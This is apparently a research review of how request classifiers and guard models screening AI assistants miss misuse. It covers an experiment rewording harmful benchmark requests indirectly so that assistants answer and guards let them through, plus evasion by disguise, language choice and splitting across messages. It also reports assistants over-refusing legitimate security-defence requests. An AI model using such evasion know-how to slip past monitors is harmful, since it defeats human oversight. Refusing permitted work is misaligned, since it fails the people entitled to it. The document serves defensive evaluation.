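Correct compliance labels have a similar limit. Ten of Quan and colleagues' models refused nothing, yet they produced a plausible and apparently toxic protein for between 0.0% and 24.4% of requests, depending on the model. Some responses that annotators would rightly label as compliance were biologically meaningless. Reading the text more carefully would not have helped much. Five language models tried to spot the dangerous sequences by reading them, and the best caught 17.5% of those that the specialised software had flagged. Judging whether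 a response gives real help towards serious harm takes someone who knows the subject or a tool that can test the output.

A misuse screen therefore needs a second set of labels, on the requests, with its own rules and its own kappa. Those labels are harder to agree on. Pattison and colleagues had to decide whether each rule in their cases was really unjust. They used a language model to keep only the cases where a reasonable observer would agree at once, without needing an argument. That was sound for an experiment, but developers who screen live traffic cannot throw out the harder requests, such as one that a security engineer and a criminal would word in the same way.

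## Testing on disguised and indirect requests

Most published figures for the share of misuse requests a classifier flags come from public benchmarks, whose requests usually state their aim openly. Karne had a language model rate the wording of 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks, and it found only 14 that implied what the user wanted instead of stating it. Someone who wants dangerous help and knows that the assistant will refuse an open request has good reason to imply their aim too.

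### Recall on answered requests

Benchmark recall also credits a classifier for catching requests that the assistant would have refused anyway, which recall on answered requests leaves out. Ordinary recall is a weighted average of recall on answered requests and recall on refused ones. If *a* is the share of misuse requests that the assistant would answer, then

recall = *a* × (recall on answered requests) + (1 − *a*) × (recall on refused requests).

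When an assistant refuses nearly everything on a benchmark, *a* is close to zero, and the result depends almost entirely on the refused requests. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the 647 requests in their bluntest wording, or roughly 600. Google's Gemma-4-31B, the assistant in Karne's main experiment, answered only 12 of the 647, and the guard flagged 6 of those 12, so only 6 of its flags changed what the user would have received.

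Counting a whole system's refusals causes the same confusion. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes tests with WildGuard placed in front of two other models. Every block produced the same fixed message, so the researchers could separate the guard's refusals from the model's own. In one setting, WildGuard blocked 28 of 100 prompts and the model refused 34 of the rest, so the guard accounted for 45% of the refusals. In another, WildGuard blocked 98 and the model refused one. These shares don't measure how many refusals the guard added, because the model might have refused the blocked prompts too, so the study also ran the models without the guard.

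To measure recall on answered requests, a developer has to send each test request to the unguarded assistant several times, label the responses, and score the classifier separately on the requests the assistant complied with. The result applies only to that combination of classifier and assistant. If she retrains the assistant, it will answer a different set of requests, so she has to measure again.

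### The same request in three wordings

Karne used this method to test how wording affects an assistant and its classifiers at the same time. The 647 requests came from Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote versions of each one at three levels of explicitness, keeping the original text for the level it already fitted. An indirect version implies the aim, a direct version states it plainly, and a blunt version states it without softening it.

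Two language models checked that all three versions made the same request with the same specifics, and sent failures back for rewriting. Two people then reviewed 100 of the sets. One judged the request unchanged in 97% of the sets and the other in all of them. They usually identified the indirect version (in 88% and 83% of sets), but ranked all three versions in the intended order of explicitness in only 38% and 33%, mostly because they judged the direct version more explicit than the blunt one. Comparisons between indirect requests and the other two versions are therefore more reliable than comparisons between direct and blunt requests.

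Gemma received every version eight times. A request counted as answered if at least one response complied, which is appropriate when people can ask again. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests (1.9%), 71 of the direct ones (11.0%) and 340 of the indirect ones (52.6%). These counts are probably low. Claude Opus 5 labelled the responses, and two people who labelled 300 of them found compliance in many that it had labelled as deflections.

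Gemma refused 344 requests every time they were worded bluntly but answered a softer wording of each. Karne calls these requests "flipped". For 284 of them, Gemma answered only the indirect wording.

Karne ran seven classifiers on all three versions. Four were guard models that read only the text: Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that reasons about a written policy before classifying a request. The other three read Gemma's activations: a linear probe on a single token, an attention probe that learns which tokens to weight, and a version of Latent Guard, the classifier built on the model's internal representation of harm. Karne set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and kept that threshold fixed across the three versions.

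| Classifier | Recall on refused requests, % (indirect / direct / blunt) | Recall on answered requests, % (indirect / direct / blunt) | Flipped requests let through, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26 / 83 / 95 | 4 / 35 / 50 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55 / 91 / 99 | 26 / 69 / 75 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63 / 89 / 100 | 47 / 73 / 75 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63 / 78 / 77 | 55 / 39 / 42 | 153 |
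| Linear probe | 67 / 84 / 95 | 21 / 35 / 58 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71 / 97 / 99 | 22 / 68 / 75 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66 / 78 / 88 | 24 / 28 / 17 | 261 |

At every level, each classifier caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones. Llama Guard 3 had the widest gap on indirect requests, where it caught about 14 of the 340 that Gemma answered. The best performer, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 44% of the flipped requests. It was also the least repeatable, with a verdict that changed between runs on 17% to 25% of requests. Its scores bunch so close to 1 that the threshold is within a hundred-millionth of 1. The table gives its majority verdict over three runs.

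AUROC, a common summary measure, can be high even when a classifier misses many harmful requests. It is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. WildGuard's AUROC on the indirect requests was 0.96, but it missed more than half of those that Gemma answered. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while a deployed classifier uses only one, usually set to keep false alarms rare.

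Allowing more false alarms narrowed the gap but did not close it. With thresholds that flagged 10% of harmless requests, far more than most services could tolerate, the four guards still missed over a third of the flipped requests on average. Setting the 1% thresholds on a second collection of real conversations widened the gap on indirect requests for all seven classifiers.

The refused and answered groups contain different requests, so the gap could also arise if Gemma answered the mild requests and the guards flagged the severe ones. To check, Karne split the indirect requests into eight harm categories. In every category, the four guards' pooled recall was higher on refused requests than on answered ones, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. Severity can still vary within a category, but the flipped requests avoid this problem because each is compared with a blunter version of itself.

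Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the second assistant in the study, answered 27 blunt, 114 direct and 482 indirect requests, even more than Gemma. Of the 470 that flipped, the guards let through between 195 and 422. The result for gpt-oss-safeguard on indirect requests was weaker than on Gemma. It caught the requests Qwen refused and those Qwen answered at almost the same rate, so its misses had little to do with what Qwen would refuse.

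The experiment has several limits as a test of misuse screening. All the requests were single messages in English. The rewriting model refused to rewrite 29 requests, mostly biological ones, so the test omits some of the gravest misuse. The benchmarks also include harassment and sexual content, which many policies prohibit but which often fall outside misuse as defined here. Only 12 blunt requests drew an answer, and Llama Guard 3 caught 6 of them, so its true recall on such requests could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%.

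*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found that classifiers missed more requests when the wording was disguised. It used requests that break rules taken from AI regulations, in 13 language settings, and worded each one plainly and then as a professional or administrative inquiry. Llama Guard 3's recall fell from 34% to 3%, and the largest Qwen3Guard's fell from 44% to 4%. A smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the relevant rule along with each request, fell from 94% to 72%. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard did not receive the rules, some of which fall outside their own policies. Their low recall on the plain requests is therefore unsurprising, but it fell further when the wording changed.

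### Why extra classifiers helped so little

On indirect requests, activation probes did worse than every guard except Llama Guard 3, even though an assistant's activations could reflect an aim that the words conceal. The harm reading inside Gemma explains much of this. Karne measured it in standard deviations of the reading on harmless requests. Indirect requests that Gemma refused averaged +3.1, and those it answered averaged +1.2. Latent Guard's threshold is +2.1, between the two averages. For the flipped requests, the reading was 3.8 standard deviations lower on the softer version, which Gemma answered, than on the blunt one. A probe trained on such activations therefore has little to detect in the requests that the assistant answers.

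Combining classifiers did not solve the problem either. When a request was flagged if either WildGuard or gpt-oss-safeguard flagged it, the pair missed 108 flipped requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless requests, and at that rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone would have missed 116. When Karne held the combined false-positive rate to 1%, no pair using this rule beat the best single classifier, and all seven together missed 184. Averaging two classifiers' scores helped for only one of the 21 pairs. The benefit of combining classifiers depends on how independent their errors are, and 15 pairs missed the same requests more often than expected if their errors were independent.

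Karne tested whether bluntness itself was driving Qwen3Guard's verdicts by changing the model's activations while leaving the text alone. Karne first averaged the shift in activations from the indirect to the blunt versions over half of the requests, then added varying amounts of that average shift to the activations for indirect requests from the other half that Gemma had answered. Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of these requests with no shift added, 57% with a fifth of the shift, 91% with half of it, and 100% with all of it. With a random shift of the same size, it flagged between 26% and 28%.

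The shift might have strengthened the guard's own harm signal, so Karne ran two variants. The full shift still raised the flag rate to 85% with the component along the guard's harm direction removed. A shift computed only from harmless requests, rewritten at the same three levels, raised it to 96%. Qwen3Guard seems to treat blunt phrasing itself as a sign of danger. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because they come from one guard and one way of finding directions, and a guard can represent harm along several directions, so removing one does not remove everything it has encoded about harm. Karne also found that retraining a guard on reworded requests recovers much of the lost recall but causes some additional false alarms.

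### Is an indirect request only a milder one?

An indirect request might ask for less than the original, in which case the assistant would be right to answer it and the guard would be right to let it through. To check for this, Karne graded Gemma's answers against the original request instead of the softened one. For 297 of the 344 flipped requests (86%), two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful. Two human reviewers found a higher share harmful, 198 of 198 answers and 194 of 200.

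The graders judged whether a response gave the user what the original request asked for in a usable form. Strictly, this measures help rather than harm, but a misuse request is one that seeks help towards harm. The milder-request objection therefore fails for most of the flipped requests, though it may hold for some of the 47 on which the graders did not both find harm.

A request can be ambiguous without being mild, though, and Karne's evidence on ambiguous requests is weaker. The two people who confirmed that the three versions asked for the same thing saw them side by side, so they could tell from the blunt version what the indirect one meant, whereas a guard has only the indirect version.

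A later study of robots, *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026), addresses this better. It attached either a harmless or a harmful reason to each of five kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove. The harmful reasons implied the harm, stated it as a fact or announced it outright. The models that control these robots cannot refuse, so the system would carry out nearly every harmful instruction, and ordinary recall comes close to recall on answered requests.

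People labelled 82% of the implied-harm instructions as harmful. Llama Guard 3 flagged 6% of them, and WildGuard and Qwen3Guard flagged none. When the instruction stated the harm as a fact, people recognised 96%, while the three guards flagged 33%, 0% and 2% respectively. Most of the gap therefore comes from the guards' failures rather than defects in the labels. The study had only 51 instructions at each level, and these guards were made for chat. Resetting their thresholds on harmless robot instructions helped, but at false positive rates of 1% to 3% the robot still carried out between half and nine-tenths of the implied-harm tasks without being flagged.

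Some ambiguity remains even for people, who missed 18% of the implied-harm instructions and called 10% of the harmless ones harmful. The stove task also shows a limit that careful reading cannot overcome. An instruction to turn on a stove is ordinary unless it includes a harmful reason, and a person who means harm can leave the reason out, which makes the request identical to a harmless one.

The problem is common when a request is disguised as part of a plausible job. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a detection accuracy of 91% on public benchmark prompts and 24% on newly written prompts with professional settings. In one of the new prompts, a person who claims to work for a supplier asks about access to a company's database. Letting it through counts as a failure in the 24% figure, but a real supplier could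 send exactly that message, and a guard that flagged it would flag genuine suppliers too. Poor detection probably explains some of the 67-point difference, and some of it must come from requests that nobody could classify from the text.

A label on a request can record what an answer would enable, but not who is asking or why. That is enough to justify blocking instructions that would help anyone do serious harm, though not to accuse the account holder. When defenders and attackers word a request the same way, reviewers need evidence from outside the message.

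### Other languages and split requests

The language of a request can also cause a guard to miss it. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, collected 440 requests for news articles based on false claims, translated them into eight languages and filled in names from 195 countries, which gave 83,660 prompts in each language. Since the prompts are the same in every language, a difference in how many a guard flags comes from the language and not the content.

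| Language | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|
| Urdu | 50.3% |
| Arabic | 46.7% |
| English | 42.6% |
| Nepali | 42.2% |
| French | 37.8% |
| Turkish | 33.8% |
| Farsi | 31.9% |
| Igbo | 9.1% |

Igbo is far behind, but English does not lead all the other languages. The English figure is low partly because many of the prompts fit none of the guard's harm categories, and a good number are too mild to count as misuse. The table compares languages well but is a weak test of protection against serious harm.

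The assistant's own behaviour also matters. Khan and colleagues found that Meta's Llama-3.3-70B agreed to write false articles about Nigeria 69% of the time in English and every time in Nepali. The guard flagged almost the same share of prompts in both languages, so a developer who compared only its recall would miss this difference and conclude that the two languages were equally safe.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well classifiers judge whole dialogues against written policies, first in English and then translated into ten African languages. Llama Guard 3's F1 score fell from 50 to 38, Qwen3Guard's from 64 to 42, and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard's from 97 to 78. The score of PolyGuard, a model trained on many languages, rose from 58 to 61. The researchers used Google Translate and discarded poor translations, but translation errors may still account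 for part of the drop.

Assistants' own refusals are sometimes weaker in English than in languages with little training data. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports this pattern in 22 of the 61 model configurations it covers in ten languages. A developer can't predict in which language refusals will be weakest, so she has to measure each one.

Guards also miss harm that a user spreads over several requests, each harmless alone. In *AgentHazard* (2026), no guard flagged more than 5% of the first steps, and the best guard flagged 27% of the complete sequences.

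### Specialised products and general models

Developers can screen requests with a commercial classifier built for the purpose, or they can ask a capable general-purpose language model whether a request is harmful. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compares the two approaches on a benchmark called BELLS. The benchmark has 990 plainly worded prompts, divided equally among harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised variants. The disguises include simple encodings, fictional framing and rewordings produced by another model. The general-purpose models received little more than an instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

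| System | Plain harmful requests caught | Disguised harmful requests caught | Plain harmless requests flagged | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Grok 2 | 84.0% | 89.0% | 7.2% | 0.896 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.7% | 82.7% | 11.5% | 0.851 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
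| NeMo (NVIDIA) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

The paper's ranking table appears to have the headings of its two detection columns swapped. For example, Lakera Guard averages 66.5% on plain requests in the paper's breakdown by harm category, but the ranking table lists that figure under disguised requests. The paper's text agrees with the breakdown, as does the column order here.

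LLM Guard and Prompt Guard appear to respond to a request's disguise and hardly at all to its content. LLM Guard caught about four in five of the disguised harmful requests and practically none of the plain ones. The accompanying post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, reports that such products flag a request for a hot chocolate recipe if it is in a familiar disguise.

The BELLS score does not penalise that behaviour. It gives a quarter of the weight to each kind of detection and half to the false positive rate on plain harmless requests, and it leaves out disguised harmless requests. A product that never flagged anything would score 0.50. LLM Guard's 0.70 is therefore less impressive than it looks, and its false positive rate of zero was measured only on plain requests, which it almost never flagged.

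The general models did better overall and were strongest on the most dangerous requests. All six flagged every plain request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while Lakera Guard flagged 63% and Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged 70%. There are reasons to be careful with the ranking. GPT-4 did the first round of labelling before people reviewed it, which may have favoured GPT-4. The researchers ran their tests in January and February 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. They tested five specialised products but had no access to the classifiers that large AI companies run on their own traffic.

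Other results partly support the general-model view. In Abdullahi and colleagues' English tests, the general model Llama-3.3-70B scored 98.5, against 50 for Llama Guard 3, though Llama Guard 3 works from fixed categories and the general model could apply the written policy. In Karne's tests, the large reasoning guard was best on answered indirect requests, but WildGuard came close and caught far more of the answered direct ones (73% against 39%). A capable model seems to help most when the classifier has to apply an unfamiliar rule or interpret a disguised request. The BELLS researchers acknowledge that using one on every request could nearly double the cost of running the assistant.

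Mariaccia and colleagues also compared each model's verdict on a prompt with its response to the same prompt sent as an ordinary request. The two conflicted on about 30% of prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than half for Mistral Large. Some of these conflicts were refusals of prompts that the model had judged harmless, so the rates don't measure recall on the requests it answered. But the conflicts do show that a model asked to judge requests can flag some that it would have answered, which makes it more useful as a screen than its refusals suggest.

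### A test plan

A developer testing a request classifier before release should score each of the following groups of requests separately, because an overall average would hide the groups the classifier handles poorly.

| Group of requests | What to report |
|---|---|
| Plainly worded misuse requests | Recall on refused and on answered requests, with the number in each |
| The same requests in indirect wording | The same two figures, and how many requests flipped and got past the classifier |
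| Each family of disguise (encoding, fiction, professional setting) | Recall on answered requests for each family |
| Each language the assistant serves | Recall on answered requests, and the assistant's own refusal rate |
| Harm spread over several messages | The share of sequences flagged before the assistant has given usable help |
| Harmless requests in every style above | The false positive rate for each style |
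| Requests that experts and attackers word alike | The share flagged, without counting each flag as right or wrong |

The threshold must be the same for every group of requests, and it should be the one the developer intends to deploy. If it varies, a classifier can look good on each group even though no single threshold would give those results. The harmless requests in each style are as important as the misuse ones. Without them, a product that flags every disguised request looks excellent, as LLM Guard does on the disguised half of BELLS. Ordinary traffic cannot replace them, because few harmless users write in code or ask a penetration tester's questions.

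The margin of error on recall depends on how many requests the assistant answered. With about 100 answered requests, the margin is ten percentage points either way when recall is near 50%. At the rates Gemma answered, a developer would need over 5,000 blunt requests to collect 100 answers, but fewer than 200 indirect ones. Developers should publish the number of answered requests beside each figure, along with how many times they sampled the assistant on each request, because eight attempts will find more answered requests than one.

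People should check the labels on the requests the classifier missed. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an English benchmark that labels many harmless prompts as harmful, which inflates a classifier's apparent miss rate. Checkers should read each indirect request without seeing the direct version, and record separately whether its aim is recognisable and whether an answer would help someone do serious harm. If an answer would help but the aim is not recognisable, the request belongs in the table's last row. For other languages, native speakers should write the requests where possible, since translating English ones carries over English ways of asking.

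Specialists will have to write some of the most serious requests, because the language models that produce most test sets may refuse to reword them, as they did with Karne's biological requests. The developer should keep part of the test set private, because public benchmark prompts tend to end up in training data, and a classifier's recall on them may partly reflect memorization.

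## Retraining to catch disguised requests, and the cost in false alarms

Guards miss many indirect requests partly because they treat blunt wording as a sign of danger. A developer can try to correct this by fine-tuning the guard, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of new examples. Fine-tuning can raise recall a great deal, but the guard may learn a new misleading pattern from the examples, which often causes false alarms.

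### How a style of wording becomes the signal

Training pushes a classifier towards any feature that separates the examples labelled unsafe from those labelled safe. Suppose every unsafe example is a roundabout question and every safe one is plain. A classifier that flags roundabout questions will get every example right without learning anything about harm. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Test data built in the same way will not reveal the fault, which appears only when someone asks a harmless question in a roundabout way.

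Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on several mixtures of data to see which shortcuts the model learned from each. Karne used 450 of the 647 harmful requests for training and 197 for testing, keeping all wordings of a request in the same set. The main measure is recall on the 105 test requests that Gemma had answered when they were worded indirectly. Karne trained each version three times and averaged the results, resetting the threshold each time to give a 1% false positive rate on WildChat.

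Two further tests measured false alarms. One used 2,000 other WildChat prompts, reworded to be indirect. The other used the 250 safe prompts in *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which were written to resemble unsafe ones. Some versions of the guard were also trained on 1,350 harmless prompts from *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), a collection built to provoke needless refusals. The last two columns below give average recall on 24 unseen sets of harmful requests, and on those that use persuasion, such as an appeal to authority.

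| Training data added to Qwen3Guard | Recall on answered indirect requests | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | XSTest safe prompts flagged | Recall, 24 unseen sets | Recall, persuasion sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% | 8% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% | 12% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% | 58% |
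| Harmful and harmless requests, three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% | 36% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% | 4% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, three wordings, plus harm-word requests and distillation | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% | 23% |

Training on the original wordings helped only modestly, probably because just 14 of the 647 originals were already indirect. It also made the guard flag 13.7% of XSTest's safe prompts. The harmless half of the training data was ordinary chat, which rarely mentions killing or stealing, so those words appeared almost entirely under the unsafe label.

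Adding all three wordings of each harmful request to the training data nearly closed the gap, raising recall to 98%. The guard caught all 88 test requests that Gemma refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. But it now flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts when they were reworded indirectly, compared with 0.7% of the same prompts as users had written them. A developer who checked false alarms only on ordinary traffic would therefore have missed the problem.

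To reduce the false alarms, Karne reworded harmless requests as well, replacing the ordinary chat prompts with 450 WildChat prompts in the same three wordings. False alarms on indirect harmless text fell to 1.1%, while recall stayed at 89%. The rewriting model used the same instructions for harmful and harmless requests, so the classifier could no longer use that model's phrasing to tell them apart. Recall on the persuasion sets dropped from 58% to 36%, which suggests that part of the earlier gain on those sets came from flagging indirectness itself.

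### When harmless examples do damage

The usual way to reduce over-flagging is to train on hard negatives, which are safe examples that look unsafe. OR-Bench contains many of them, but both versions of the guard trained on it performed worse.

Adding it to the original wordings cut recall on answered indirect requests to 4%, and the guard caught nothing in the persuasion sets. Adding it to the version with rewordings on both sides did harm that was harder to notice. Recall on the held-out requests stayed at 91% and false alarms on XSTest fell by a point, so it would have looked like a small success on those two tests alone. But recall on the unseen sets fell back to 44%, the guard's level before retraining, and recall on the persuasion sets fell to 4%.

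Karne's explanation is that OR-Bench prompts are indirect requests on harm-related subjects, all labelled safe, and persuasive misuse requests are written in much the same way, so the guard learned to discount that style whether or not the request was harmful. Wrong labels cannot account for much of the effect, because Cui and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the prompts they kept as safe are harmful, which would be about 24 of the 1,350.

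In the last row of the table, Karne tried to reduce the XSTest false alarms without this side effect. The training data gained 450 safe requests that contain harm words, again in three wordings, and the training objective gained a distillation term. Distillation here means penalising the retrained guard when its verdict on a harmless request moves away from the untouched guard's. For each training example, the quantity to minimise is

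loss = −log p(correct label) + w · [harmless] · Σₖ sₖ log(sₖ / tₖ),

where sₖ and tₖ are the probabilities that the retrained and untouched guards give to verdict k (safe, controversial or unsafe), [harmless] is 1 for harmless examples and 0 for harmful ones, and w is a weight, set to 1. XSTest false alarms halved to 4.8%, though the 95% intervals for the two versions overlap (6.3% to 13.1% before, 2.6% to 7.5% after). Recall on persuasion fell by another 13 points.

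False alarms can also lead to missed misuse, because limiting them can require a higher threshold. Another version was trained on the harm-word requests without any ordinary harmless ones. It flagged only 0.3% of XSTest, but it scored 7% to 11% of ordinary WildChat prompts near the maximum, so the threshold had to rise to 0.9995 to keep false alarms at 1%. At that threshold, recall was 40% on answered indirect requests and 18% on the unseen sets.

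### How much the retraining gained

A retrained guard should also beat the old guard with a looser threshold, since loosening the threshold requires no training. Qwen3Guard retrained on both sides clearly does so on the held-out indirect requests, catching 89% of them while flagging 1% of harmless chat. The original catches only 68%, even with a threshold loose enough to flag 10% of harmless chat.

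Retraining's advantage is much smaller on the unseen sets. If the untouched guard may flag 2% of harmless chat instead of 1%, it catches 53% of the requests in those sets, about as many as the retrained versions in the fifth and last rows catch at 1%. At the 2% setting, the untouched guard flags only 1.6% of XSTest. On the unseen sets, retraining therefore improved detection about as much as doubling the false-alarm allowance would have, and it came with more false alarms on prompts with alarming words.

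The average also covers less variety than a reader might expect from 24 sets, because 21 of them are versions of SORRY-Bench in different dialects, translations, ciphers and styles of persuasion. The other three are WildJailbreak, WildGuardTest and ToxicChat.

The same retraining had a similar effect on a second guard, Llama Guard 3. Recall rose from 5% to 99% with the three harmful wordings, or to 91% when the harmless requests were reworded too. False alarms on indirect harmless text fell from 38.3% to 1.3%. However, the side effects were larger than for the first guard. Llama Guard 3 flagged 29.6% of XSTest after training on reworded harmful and harmless requests, and 13.3% in the version with distillation.

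These results cover two guards and one assistant, since Gemma's responses alone determined which requests counted as answered. Karne did not retrain any activation probes. The same model also wrote the indirect wordings for both training and testing, so the 89% measures how well the guard handles requests written in that model's style. The 36% on the persuasion sets, which other people designed, is probably a better guide to how the guard would handle a stranger's wording.

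### Three benchmarks for false alarms

XSTest, OR-Bench and the newer FalseReject were built to measure over-refusal by assistants, but a developer can also run a guard on them and count the prompts it flags.

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest's 250 safe prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten types. The types include words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games, dictionary definitions, historical events and the private details of fictional characters. The team also made 200 unsafe prompts by minimally editing the safe ones, for example by changing a question about killing a Python process to one about killing a person. The unsafe prompts show whether a model does well on the safe ones only because it answers everything.

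Llama 2, with the instructions Meta originally shipped, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts about violent or unsafe-sounding acts in harmless settings such as games. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to lexical overfitting, a form of shortcut learning in which a model is oversensitive to particular words. They could not check this against Llama's training data, because Meta had not published it. Karne's results with the harm-word requests fit the explanation, since putting such words under the safe label reduced the false alarms.

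OR-Bench is far larger and mostly machine-made. Cui and colleagues had Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, write harmful prompts in ten categories and then turn each into five harmless ones that an assistant might still refuse. Three other models voted on whether the results were safe, and 80,000 passed. A subset of about 1,000 contains only prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused. OR-Bench also includes 600 harmful prompts, which serve the same purpose as XSTest's unsafe ones. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

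Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, generated 16,000 prompts in 44 categories. One model tried to write harmless requests that looked dangerous, another criticised them, and a prompt was kept only if at least one model in a test pool refused it. Human annotators then chose 1,100 prompts for the test set, keeping those that seemed sensitive but that an assistant could answer safely given enough context. Some of these are safe to answer only under an assumption about the user, so a refusal is not always a clear mistake.

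Zhang and colleagues ran the same models on all three benchmarks and found average refusal rates of 12.1% on XSTest, 6.2% on OR-Bench and 40.5% on FalseReject. The sixfold range therefore comes from how people chose the prompts. Selecting prompts that models refuse necessarily makes the rate high. Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench this way because prompts sampled at random from ordinary datasets produce very few refusals. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full OR-Bench and 99.8% of its hard subset.

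A low false-alarm rate on one of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of a low rate in real traffic. Röttger and colleagues caution that passing their own test, XSTest, does not show a general strength, although failing it does reveal a specific weakness. Karne found mismatches in both directions. WildGuard flagged none of XSTest's safe prompts at a threshold where it flagged 1% of WildChat. The version of Qwen3Guard trained on rewordings from both sides flagged 9.4% of XSTest but only 0.8% of ordinary WildChat prompts.

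Even on real conversations, a classifier's flag rate in one collection is a poor guide to its rate in another. When Karne applied the thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat to LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, the seven classifiers flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of its prompts. Long messages and conversations already flagged as toxic had also been removed from both collections, though a live service would have to screen them. Benchmarks of this kind can show which harmless requests a guard gets wrong, but a developer needs a sample of her own traffic to learn how often that happens.

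### Who gets flagged by mistake

An average false positive rate doesn't show that the errors mostly affect people whose legitimate work uses language associated with harm. The best evidence for this concerns computer security.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three assistants from 2024 refused 12.2% of them overall, with rates of 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama-3.3-70B. The assistants refused 43.8% of requests about securing a system's configuration and 34.3% of those about malware analysis, but they refused none about reading logs.

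The assistants refused 30.5% of requests that contained a word such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest. Such words don't fully explain the refusals, though. A classifier that used only the presence of these words and of claims of authorisation predicted refusals little better than chance (AUROC 0.57), while one that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt reached 0.83. The assistants seem to have refused requests that resembled an attack in overall meaning, as defenders' questions often do.

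Stating that the work was authorised did not reduce refusals. Assistants refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition and 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues used a model to remove those mentions without changing the task, the refusal rate on the same requests fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop could be chance, since assistants' answers vary between attempts, but it suggests that the claim itself raised suspicion. The paper also reports a 50% refusal rate for requests with both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation, but the published percentages imply that this figure rests on only about ten conversations.

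The refusal labels came from a list of stock phrases. On 200 responses that people also labelled, the list marked 50% as refusals and people marked 35%. The two agreed on 80% of the responses, so about 35 of the list's 100 refusals were wrong, and it missed about 5 real ones. The paper therefore treats its refusal rates as upper bounds. But if 5% of the roughly 2,100 responses that the list did not mark as refusals were also missed refusals, they would offset nearly all the false ones, and the overall rate could be about right even though many individual labels are wrong.

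These are mistaken refusals by assistants, and a request classifier might make fewer of these mistakes. But it would probably make the same ones if its training labels came from refusals, or if attack vocabulary appeared only in examples labeled unsafe.

Stated context can also have the opposite effect. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, describe two requests to collect credentials from a company's cloud storage and erase the logs. The requests differed only in their opening passage, yet three leading models refused one and carried out the other. A single pair shows that the inconsistency exists but not how common it is. Together with the competition data, it suggests that stating a purpose changes assistants' decisions unpredictably, and that someone who means harm can choose wording that gets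 the request accepted.

Linder and colleagues propose judging requests by their technical content rather than their stated purpose. Experts rate each request on how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. An organisation then sets its own rule based on the five ratings. Their strictest example rule allows a request only if the risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate, and it would refuse both versions of the cloud request.

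The framework's main advantage is that it accounts for the harm of false alarms, through its ratings for defensive benefit and legitimate frequency. For example, two nearly identical requests about making a script run at startup get different ratings because administrators often do this on Windows but rarely on a network device. The ratings are still expert judgements, and Linder and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree, that legitimate frequency should come from data, and that rating requests one at a time misses attacks spread over several messages. Ignoring purpose would also deprive account reviewers of useful evidence when a user openly announces a crime.

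### Judging a claimed improvement

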